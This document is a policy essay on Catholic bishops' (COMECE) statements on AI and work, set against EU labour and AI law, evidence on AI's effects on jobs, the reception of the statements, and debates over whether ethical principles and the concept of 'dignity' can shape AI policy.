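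COMECE's social affairs commission wrote the paper with help from academics, young people, trade unionists and Catholic organisations. FAFCE (2026), the federation of Catholic family associations, which attends the commission's meetings as an observer, says the paper came out of two years of discussion. The work therefore began well before Leo XIV published his encyclical. Although the paper does not derive from the statement, both start from dignity, solidarity, subsidiarity and the common good, so the paper still gives a fair idea of what these principles mean for employment policy.

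### Why work is more than income

COMECE argues that work is a fundamental part of human dignity, personal development and participation in society, as well as a source of income. Unemployed people have no less dignity on this view, but work is one way people develop their abilities and find a place among others. If software takes over a bookkeeper's job, benefits can replace her salary but not her colleagues or the use of her skills. COMECE (2018) had already called work an integral part of human identity in a paper on the same subject.

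In the fourth chapter of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV devotes a section to "the dignity of work at a time of digital transition". He discusses in turn the value of work, unemployment, an economy that values dignity, and the prospects of families and young people. COMECE's paper covers similar ground and also links employment with family life. The Italian journal *LavoroDirittiEuropa* asked lawyers, trade unionists, business people and economists to discuss the encyclical. Famiglia Cristiana's *Leone XIV e l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) sums up their view that Leo wants people to govern AI so that work remains human, dignified and free, but does not oppose the technology.

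The idea appears in John Paul II's *Laborem exercens* (1981), which distinguishes work in the objective sense (tools, techniques and output) from work in the subjective sense (the person who does it), and gives priority to the person. For example, a delivery app that shortens a round by four minutes improves the work in the objective sense, but makes it worse for the courier as a person if she now skips her breaks and cannot question the route.

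Many people would disagree that work has this value. Some work only for the money and would happily take it without the job, and a liberal state arguably should not tell them that they are missing something. The disagreement hardly affects rules on surveillance or dismissal, because a courier who cares only about her pay also wants to know why an app has blocked her. It would matter a great deal if AI destroyed jobs on a large scale. A government that saw work only as income could then just pay the people who lost their jobs, while the bishops would also want the government to help them find other work.

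### COMECE's requests and current law

Parra (2026) summarises the recommendations in *Los obispos europeos reflexionan sobre cómo configurar un futuro del trabajo justo*, written for the Spanish Catholic workers' movement ACO. The summary follows the paper's four headings: fair work, family life, AI and robotisation, and participation. The table lists the requests about AI or general working conditions alongside EU law.

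| What COMECE asks for | EU law today | Whether the EU could do more |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves people's abilities and does not replace human responsibility | AI for hiring and managing workers is high-risk and will need human oversight from December 2027 | Yes, through minimum standards for working conditions |
| Protection from surveillance | Data protection law limits monitoring, and the AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work | Yes |
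| Protection from discrimination and exclusion | Equality directives apply to decisions made with software | Yes, though most new equality laws need every government's consent |
| Access to training and retraining | Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but there is no general right to retraining | Mainly through funding and recommendations |
| A say for workers in technological change | Employers must tell staff before using high-risk AI (from December 2027), and larger firms must consult them on major changes to how work is organised | Yes |
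| Proper rest and a right to disconnect | Employees get at least 11 hours' rest a day, but EU law contains no right to disconnect | Yes |
| Decent wages | A 2022 directive promotes adequate minimum wages without fixing their level | Very little, because the treaties exclude pay |

Besides hiring software, the AI Act's high-risk list covers software that influences promotion or dismissal, evaluates performance, or assigns tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. The ban on emotion recognition is narrow. A call centre may not use software to detect irritation in its agents' voices, but it may count the seconds between their calls. The ban applies only to biometric data, so it also does not cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of her emails.

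The Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains the EU's most detailed rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Lawmakers based it on the EU's powers over working conditions and data protection. The data protection power allowed them to protect self-employed people too, whom EU labour law usually leaves out.

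### A courier whose account an algorithm suspends

Suppose a courier delivers meals through an app in a country that has implemented the directive. On a Friday evening her phone loses its signal between tall buildings, and her position on the map jumps by a kilometre. The platform's software flags this as an attempt to fake her location and recommends suspending her account. She normally earns €80 an evening, five evenings a week.

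By her first day of work, the platform had to tell her that it uses automated systems, what they monitor, and on what grounds it may suspend her. It may not collect data about her while she is not working or offering to work. It may never process her private conversations or data on her emotional state, or use data to predict whether she will join a union.

The software may recommend the suspension, but a human being must decide on it. The platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and name a contact person she can discuss the facts with. If she asks for a review, the platform must answer precisely and in writing within two weeks. If the suspension violated her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if that is no longer possible. A two-week suspension would cost her €800, so she may also need to claim her lost earnings. The directive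 requires governments to give her access to dispute resolution and redress.

The platform probably treats her as self-employed. When the Commission proposed the directive in 2021, it estimated that 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms and that up to 5.5 million of them might be wrongly classified. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, the law now presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. As an employee, she would also be protected against unfair dismissal under national law, and the platform could not use its software to put undue pressure on her.

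If her government missed the deadline, she cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. She would still have data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made by software alone. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal applied this law to several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered the staff's role in most of them little more than symbolic.

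The same problem could weaken the new directive, which, like the AI Act, sets no minimum time for a decision. The directive does require platforms to ensure that the people who oversee these systems have the competence, training and authority to overrule them, and it protects those people from dismissal for doing so.

An Italian case shows how little human attention such a decision may receive. In October 2022, Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence while delivering for Glovo. The company then sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Italian data protection authority investigated and in November 2024 fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers.

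A warehouse worker would have less protection than the courier. If similar software recommends dismissing him for scanning too few parcels an hour, the Platform Work Directive does not apply, because his employer is not a platform. Until December 2027, he has to rely on data protection law and national labour law.

### Evidence on jobs and working conditions

So far, little evidence suggests that AI is reducing total employment in Europe. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records and compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users and non-users. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the economists found no effect on earnings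 or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent.

Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) studied firms instead, using survey data on more than 12,000 in the EU and the United States. Firms that adopt AI may have been doing better anyway, so the researchers used adoption among similar American firms to isolate AI's effect on European ones. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by about 4 per cent and found no fall in employment in the short run.

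Both studies rely mostly on data up to 2024, when companies used AI mainly as an assistant. Agents that can complete a day's work alone may have different effects. Averages can also hide losses among beginners. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in US payroll data that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Whether AI caused the whole fall is disputed, because interest rates rose and technology firms cut hiring at around the same time.

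European statistics are poorly suited to detecting such changes early. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) report that participants at a Brussels workshop chose four indicators to watch: vacancies for junior staff, AI use in each occupation, changes in how firms are structured, and the share of national income that goes to workers. Goodger and Wierzbicka want a unit in the Commission's employment department to publish these figures continuously, and they want AI companies to be required to give researchers data on how people use their products. Such figures would make COMECE's call for retraining easier to act on, because a government needs to know which workers to retrain.

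The effects on working conditions are easier to see. The Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states for a 2025 report. About 30 per cent used AI at work, and 37 per cent said their employer monitored their working hours digitally. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the four European countries (France, Germany, Italy and Spain), an average of 79 per cent said their firm used at least one such tool.

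That figure includes harmless tools, and neither survey shows how often monitoring hurts anyone. Most managers thought the software improved their decisions, but 28 per cent worried that it was unclear who was accountable if it was wrong, and 27 per cent that they could not easily follow its logic. COMECE wants managers to take responsibility for the result, which they can hardly do if they cannot follow the logic.

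### Whether other workers need the courier's rights

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management that would cover all workplaces. Two weeks earlier the Commission's *Quality Jobs Roadmap* (2025) had set out wider plans for employment, and the Commission had begun consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act. The treaties require two rounds of such consultation before the Commission can propose a law on working conditions. The Commission planned to propose the Act at the end of 2026, so COMECE published its paper late in the process, although its social affairs commission had discussed the Act in March.

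Trade unions want binding rules, and ETUC (2026), the main European confederation, called for them in its reply to the consultation. Unions have long complained that the AI Act is essentially a product safety law that lets the makers of most management software assess their own products and gives workers no say in whether their employer buys them. CESI, a smaller confederation, asks for transparency, human oversight and limits on surveillance in its *Quality jobs roadmap time to deliver*. These demands are close to COMECE's. In March, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026) adopted an opinion on how AI could make work safer, fairer and more fulfilling.

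Employers reply that the EU already has enough law on the subject. BusinessEurope, their main confederation, argues that the EU should enforce its existing rules on data protection, equality, workplace safety, consultation and AI before adding more. Further duties would also raise costs when European firms are already slow to adopt AI. In the EESC's *Europe is our business* (2026), the committee's employers' group argues more generally that competitiveness allows Europe to create prosperity and security.

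The employers are right that a badly drafted law could do harm. If it defined algorithmic management too broadly, a café with 12 staff might have to carry out an impact assessment for an app that fills the weekly rota from their stated availability. But the warehouse worker, unlike the courier, has no specific right under existing EU law to written reasons for an automated recommendation to dismiss him, or to a reply within two weeks.

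Extending these rights to him would cost far less than a new system of assessments, since many countries already require employers to justify a dismissal. It would also fit the evidence, which shows widespread monitoring but little job loss. Parra does not report that COMECE endorsed a directive on algorithmic management, though the bishops sometimes back particular laws. In a position paper on the ecological transition, COMECE encouraged members of the Parliament to support a report asking for a new directive to protect workers and regions affected by industrial change.

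## How the statement was received and whether statements of principle change policy

Unlike COMECE's employment paper, the October statement gives officials little to accept or reject. Seven weeks after COMECE published it, no EU institution, government, AI company, other church or secular organisation appears to have replied publicly. Almost all the coverage came from Catholic media, which mostly repeated the press release.

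### What the coverage stressed

The statement gives its eight principles equal rank, and editors chose different ones to emphasize. The KNA report *EU-Bischofskommission* opened with the wish that the EU take the lead in regulating AI. EWTN's summary line, which Crossmap News carried in *EU bishops set out 8 principles* (2026), put Europe's digital capacities first. Darmoros (2026) used the warning against reducing people to data as the headline of *Biskupi UE*, on a Polish Catholic portal. Kruse (2026) chose human dignity in *EU-bisschoppen*, for the Dutch church's website. The only general newspaper among these outlets, Brazil's Gazeta do Povo, reprinted EWTN's text. Neither KNA nor EWTN quoted a politician, a company or a critic.

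The closest thing to an official EU response came four months before the statement and concerned Leo XIV's encyclical. *EU tells EWTN News that Pope Leo’s AI vision mirrors Europe’s own* (Camara, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the Commission "could not agree more" with the Pope's vision. "What the Pope describes is what Europe is already doing," he said, citing the AI Act, data protection law and the EU's rules for large platforms. That same month, the Parliament voted to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems. Michael McNamara, who had helped negotiate the delay, called it regrettable but said that the requirements for human oversight and a human override "all remain in place". Those requirements are still in the Act but do not apply before December 2027.

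Regnier could give the same reply to the October statement. He would have found it harder to answer a request with a date, such as a request that examination boards should tell candidates about marking software from August 2026, as originally planned.

Companies also paid more attention to the Pope than to the bishops. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the presentation of the encyclical at the Vatican. No AI company is known to have done anything similar for the bishops' text, unsurprisingly, since most people with time for only one Catholic document on AI would choose the encyclical.

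### The February dialogue and the fear of exclusion

COMECE does much of its persuading in meetings. In February 2026 it held a dialogue in Brussels on the ethics of AI with European Future Talks, a partner organisation. Camara's *Will AI marginalize the faithful?* reports that Friederike Ladenburger, COMECE's adviser on ethics, research and health, warned there that faith groups could lose their voice if mainly "technical, commercial, and regulatory actors" shaped the guidance on the AI Act. She gave the example of health care, where software that helps decide which patient a doctor sees first can affect who gets treatment at all. The Commission had just missed its deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems, so the people drafting the details still had time to consider such concerns.

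Philip McDonagh, a former Irish ambassador to the Holy See who now directs a centre on religion and international relations at Dublin City University, said that faith groups reach an estimated 84 per cent of the world's population through trusted networks. That figure seems high, because the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, estimated that about 76 per cent of people identified with a religion in 2020, and many of them never hear from a religious organisation about technology. McDonagh's more modest point, that churches could help teach people about AI, does not depend on the figure. For example, a parish that runs a weekly lunch for pensioners can warn them about cloned voices on the telephone more easily than a government ministry can.

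The fear of exclusion had some basis, but churches were not the worst affected. The AI Act provides for an advisory forum through which outside groups can comment on how the EU applies the law. In April, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the Commission's AI Office had given no timetable for it. *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the forum as civil society's only formal way into the process. The forum was set up in June, nine months after applications closed and too late to advise on the Digital Omnibus. About a fifth of its members (36 of 174) represent non-profit organisations, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, published by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law. Churches could still use the Article 17 dialogue, as McDonagh recommended.

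### The June seminars

The institutions held two Article 17 seminars on AI on consecutive days in June. The Commission's seminar, on 8 June, dealt with the ethical and social impact of AI. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, gave one of the opening speeches, so participants had direct access to the official in charge of applying the Act.

On 9 June, the Parliament held a seminar on health, loneliness and digital risks, hosted by Antonella Sberna, the vice-president responsible for the dialogue. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, and Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for Article 17, sent video messages. A senior Commission official and a representative of Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, attended in person (COMECE, 2026). The moral theologian Emmanuel Agius spoke for COMECE on a panel on regulating digital environments. He described loneliness as a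 growing public health concern and warned of addictive behaviour and disinformation, Camara writes. In his view, technology should add to human relationships and care without replacing them.

The seminar also included a panel on young people, at Sberna's request. Paweł Wątor, a Salesian priest and professor who represented the youth organisation Don Bosco International, asked for more money for community projects, education and prevention, according to Salesian Bulletin's *EU Parliament* (2026). None of the published accounts mentions a request to change a particular bill, although the Parliament's vote on the Omnibus was close. The seminar gave COMECE an audience of officials, but there is no sign so far that any of them changed a law because of it.

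### The secularist objection to Article 17

Secular organisations have long argued that Article 17 gives churches a privilege. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union already commits the institutions to a dialogue with associations and civil society, so bishops could take part on the same terms as trade unions or environmental groups. Bishops also speak for a church whose members often disagree with them, and many Europeans have no religion. Another concern is that churches will use talks on one subject to advance their aims on another. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) spoke to Catholic legislators about AI in August and also encouraged them to promote policies that strengthen marriage and families. He presented these policies as a defence against technology that erodes family life, but a humanist may see them as a long-standing church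 request raised in a discussion of AI.

COMECE defends the access by pointing to what churches contribute. Ladenburger said in February that their involvement helps preserve a values-based approach. The treaty supports her to some extent, because it recognises the "specific contribution" of churches and philosophical organisations. COMECE can also reply that its access is not exclusive. COMECE's *European Parliament to host Article 17 Dialogue Seminar* (2026), the invitation to the June event, says that anyone could attend and that non-confessional organisations would take part.

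Humanists do use the channel, and at the Commission's seminar they used it well. Dorothea Winter, an ethicist at the Humanist University in Berlin, made three demands, which Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026) sets out:

- a right to have a person review any consequential automated decision, whether an authority or a company made it
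- consultation of workers before an employer introduces AI for scheduling, evaluation or surveillance
- a public trust, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and on public broadcasting, to govern computing power and training data that public money has paid for

Winter also said that the Commission's digital reform package treats the human being as "raw material for AI development". The bishops make much the same complaint in their principle that people must not become data or commodities. Her public trust would be one way to govern the digital commons, and she gave officials more to act on than the bishops did in their list.

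Equal treatment has not always been automatic. In 2013 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found that the Commission had wrongly refused a seminar proposed by the European Humanist Federation. The Commission then published guidelines for the dialogue. Since churches and humanists now have the same formal rights, the objection applies more strongly to groups that are neither. While the advisory forum did not exist, a patients' association had no comparable way to put its case on the AI Act to the head of the AI Office. The institutions could answer most of this objection by holding separate, regular meetings with such groups while continuing to meet the bishops.

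### The American bishops' ten steps and the Rome Call

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) published a similar list six weeks before COMECE did. Catholic Culture's *USCCB publishes brief text on AI* dates it to 3 September 2026. USCCB's *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity* is a one-page list of ten commands with no explanation, such as "Promote the Dignity of Work". Most are aims rather than steps. For example, "Defend Truth in the Digital Age" doesn't specify what to do.

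The Rome Call for AI Ethics is older and differs in that organisations sign it. The Pontifical Academy for Life presented it in February 2020. The academy had invited the leaders of Microsoft and IBM, according to The Tablet, a British Catholic weekly. Both companies signed, as did the UN's food agency and the Italian government. The signatories endorse six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security with privacy. According to Catholic News Agency, they also accept that technology must include everyone, aim at the good of humankind and care for the planet, and that people should know when they are dealing with a machine.

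| | COMECE's statement | US bishops' ten steps | Rome Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2026 | September 2026 | February 2020 |
| Addressee | The EU and its member states, with a share of responsibility for businesses, schools and citizens | Nobody by name | Companies, governments, universities and religious bodies that sign |
| Subjects prominent here and less so in the other two | Subsidiarity, the digital commons, democracy and the rule of law | Children, work and truth | Reliability |
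| What the addressee commits to | Nothing | Nothing | The principles, voluntarily |
| Follow-up | A promise to "accompany" the EU | None on the page | A Vatican foundation promotes the text and recruits signatories, without audits or penalties |

The American page has more substance than it appears to, because it summarises earlier work. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* reports that in June 2025 the chairmen of several of the conference's committees wrote to Congress with principles and policy recommendations. Their requests included more transparency and regulation of autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *AI must protect dignity, say US bishops*. The ten steps quote this letter, so a reader can find the longer argument. COMECE could have quoted its detailed 2020 paper in the same way, but its release does not mention it.

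The Rome Call has gained many signatories, including Jewish and Muslim leaders in 2023 and the technology company Cisco and representatives of several Asian religions in 2024. It is harder to establish whether the Call has changed what companies do. The text singles out facial recognition as a technology that needs regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM gave up its general facial recognition products and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police forces until a federal law governed it. Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own program in the same week. All three companies acted during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, which explain the timing much better than the Rome Call does.

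### Whether principles change anything without enforcement

Many statements of AI principles existed before the Rome Call. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives and set out what became the standard objection that such lists achieve little. He noticed that the initiatives were converging on the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Catholic writers sometimes start from the same four. In *Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church* (2025), Trębski adds a fifth, explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. He finds wide agreement between Catholic teaching and secular rules such as the AI Act.

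Mittelstadt did not find the agreement reassuring. He argued that AI development lacks the conditions that make principles work in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, whereas a developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with the user's. Doctors can also learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history, and they can rely on tested methods of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees and consent procedures. A doctor who betrays a patient can lose the right to practise, while a programmer who ignores a code of ethics usually faces no penalty. Without these conditions, two companies can both endorse fairness and mean incompatible things by it, as the different error rates in the Dutch benefits example show. Mittelstadt's proposed remedies included licences for developers of high-risk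 systems.

Later evidence mostly supports him. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary promises they had made to the White House in 2023. The average company had publicly shown that it met only about half of the criteria. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, so these figures are a lower limit on what they have done. Google, a clearer case, promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, then dropped the promise in February 2025 without needing anyone's permission.

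A case involving Microsoft is more mixed. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and, in September, cut the unit off from some services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had signed the Rome Call five years earlier, but journalists had to find the problem. They and protesting Microsoft employees could then hold the company to its written rule against mass surveillance.

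This is close to the reply that Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, made in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She conceded that principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but thought they could influence the culture in which developers work, so that some choices come to seem unacceptable. Such influence is plausible, but it would be slow and hard to measure. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave software engineers and students a set of ethical dilemmas from their work. Participants who were told to consider their profession's code of ethics decided no differently from the rest. The experiment tested a few minutes' exposure to a code, not the effect of a workplace culture, but it gives reason to doubt that publishing a list of principles achieves much.

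Principles have had more effect where lawmakers took them up. The AI Act's preamble refers to the voluntary guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. Those guidelines called for human agency and oversight, and Article 14 of the Act contains a similar requirement, backed by fines. The group was well placed to influence the law because the Commission was about to draft it. The bishops' list arrived two years after the AI Act and three months after its revision. It could still influence the standards and guidelines that the Commission has yet to finish, but these are technical texts that will need more detail than eight sentences can provide.

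Leo XIV, who wants institutions to apply the principles, told the legislators in August that oversight of AI can operate at local, national and international level. At the Commission's June seminar, a Protestant speaker made a more practical proposal. Thomas Ploug, a Danish professor representing the Conference of European Churches, an association of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, wanted people to have "actionable rights" with which they can protect themselves and influence where AI is used. *CEC contributes to EU dialogue on ethical and social impact* (Conference of European Churches, 2026) summarises his speech.

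The difference between a principle and an actionable right matters to a woman whose bank refuses her a loan based on a program's recommendation. If her government endorses the principle that human agency is paramount, she can complain to her member of parliament, but a right to human review would let her request one from the bank and go to court if it ignored her. Winter's first demand would give her that right even if an employee had clicked to confirm the refusal, when data protection law may not help.

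COMECE could answer much of Mittelstadt's objection with little extra work, because it already publishes an annual report. In the next one, it could name one law it wants the EU to adopt or keep for each of the eight principles. A year later, it could record what happened to each law.

### Whether "dignity" is too vague to decide cases

A principle backed by a court and a fine is still useless if nobody can tell when someone has broken it. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin made this charge against dignity in a short editorial, *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003). She argued that in medical ethics the word either repeats what people already mean by respect for persons and their autonomy, or serves as a slogan. For example, people say that letting medical students practise procedures on newly dead bodies offends the dignity of the dead. Macklin replied that a corpse has no autonomy to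 respect, and that the real concern is for the wishes and feelings of living people, such as the relatives. She thought "dignity" added nothing once someone had stated that concern. She suspected that the word owed some of its popularity to religious sources, especially Catholic ones.

Her argument also applies to AI. Suppose a care home offers a lonely 84-year-old resident a chatbot to talk to. Her daughter says it is undignified to leave an old woman with a machine. The resident says she enjoys the conversations and that forbidding them would be undignified. Both use the word correctly, so appealing to dignity cannot settle their disagreement. They might settle it by asking whether the resident understands that the chatbot is a program, whether she can stop when she likes, and whether the home has cut staff hours because the chatbot keeps her quiet. Agius's rule that technology should add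 to human care and not replace it is useful here because it directs attention to the last question.

The best reply to Macklin comes from decades of court decisions on dignity. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The passengers would probably have died anyway, so counting lives favoured the law. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects of an operation to save others. Autonomy alone does not explain this result very well, since the hijackers had already taken away the passengers' power to choose. The court's test also makes the bishops' phrase about reducing people to data somewhat more specific.

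Zubair Haqbin came to Belgium from Afghanistan as a minor without his parents and applied for asylum. After a brawl at his reception centre, the authorities excluded him for 15 days, and he said he spent the nights in a Brussels park or with friends. In *Haqbin* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state may punish an asylum seeker for serious misconduct but may not withdraw housing, food or clothing, even briefly, because that would leave him unable to meet his most basic needs. The Court relied on the EU directive on reception conditions, read in the light of the right to dignity in the Charter.

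If a reception agency bought software to recommend penalties, *Haqbin* would forbid the agency to act on a recommendation to put someone on the street, however accurately the program predicted further violence. A lawyer could explain this rule to the programmers in a sentence. Macklin could still answer that the sentence needs to mention only "basic needs", not dignity. She would have a point, but the judges needed a legal reason to put basic needs above discipline in the centre, and that reason was dignity.

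Dignity therefore works best as a minimum standard for how people are treated. It helps much less in choosing between two acceptable uses of AI, or in a case like the care home's, where each side can appeal to it. Lawmakers can partly solve this problem by translating dignity into narrower conditions, as they did in the ban on AI-made intimate images. Under that ban, a judge can decide from the evidence whether the person shown is identifiable and has explicitly consented.
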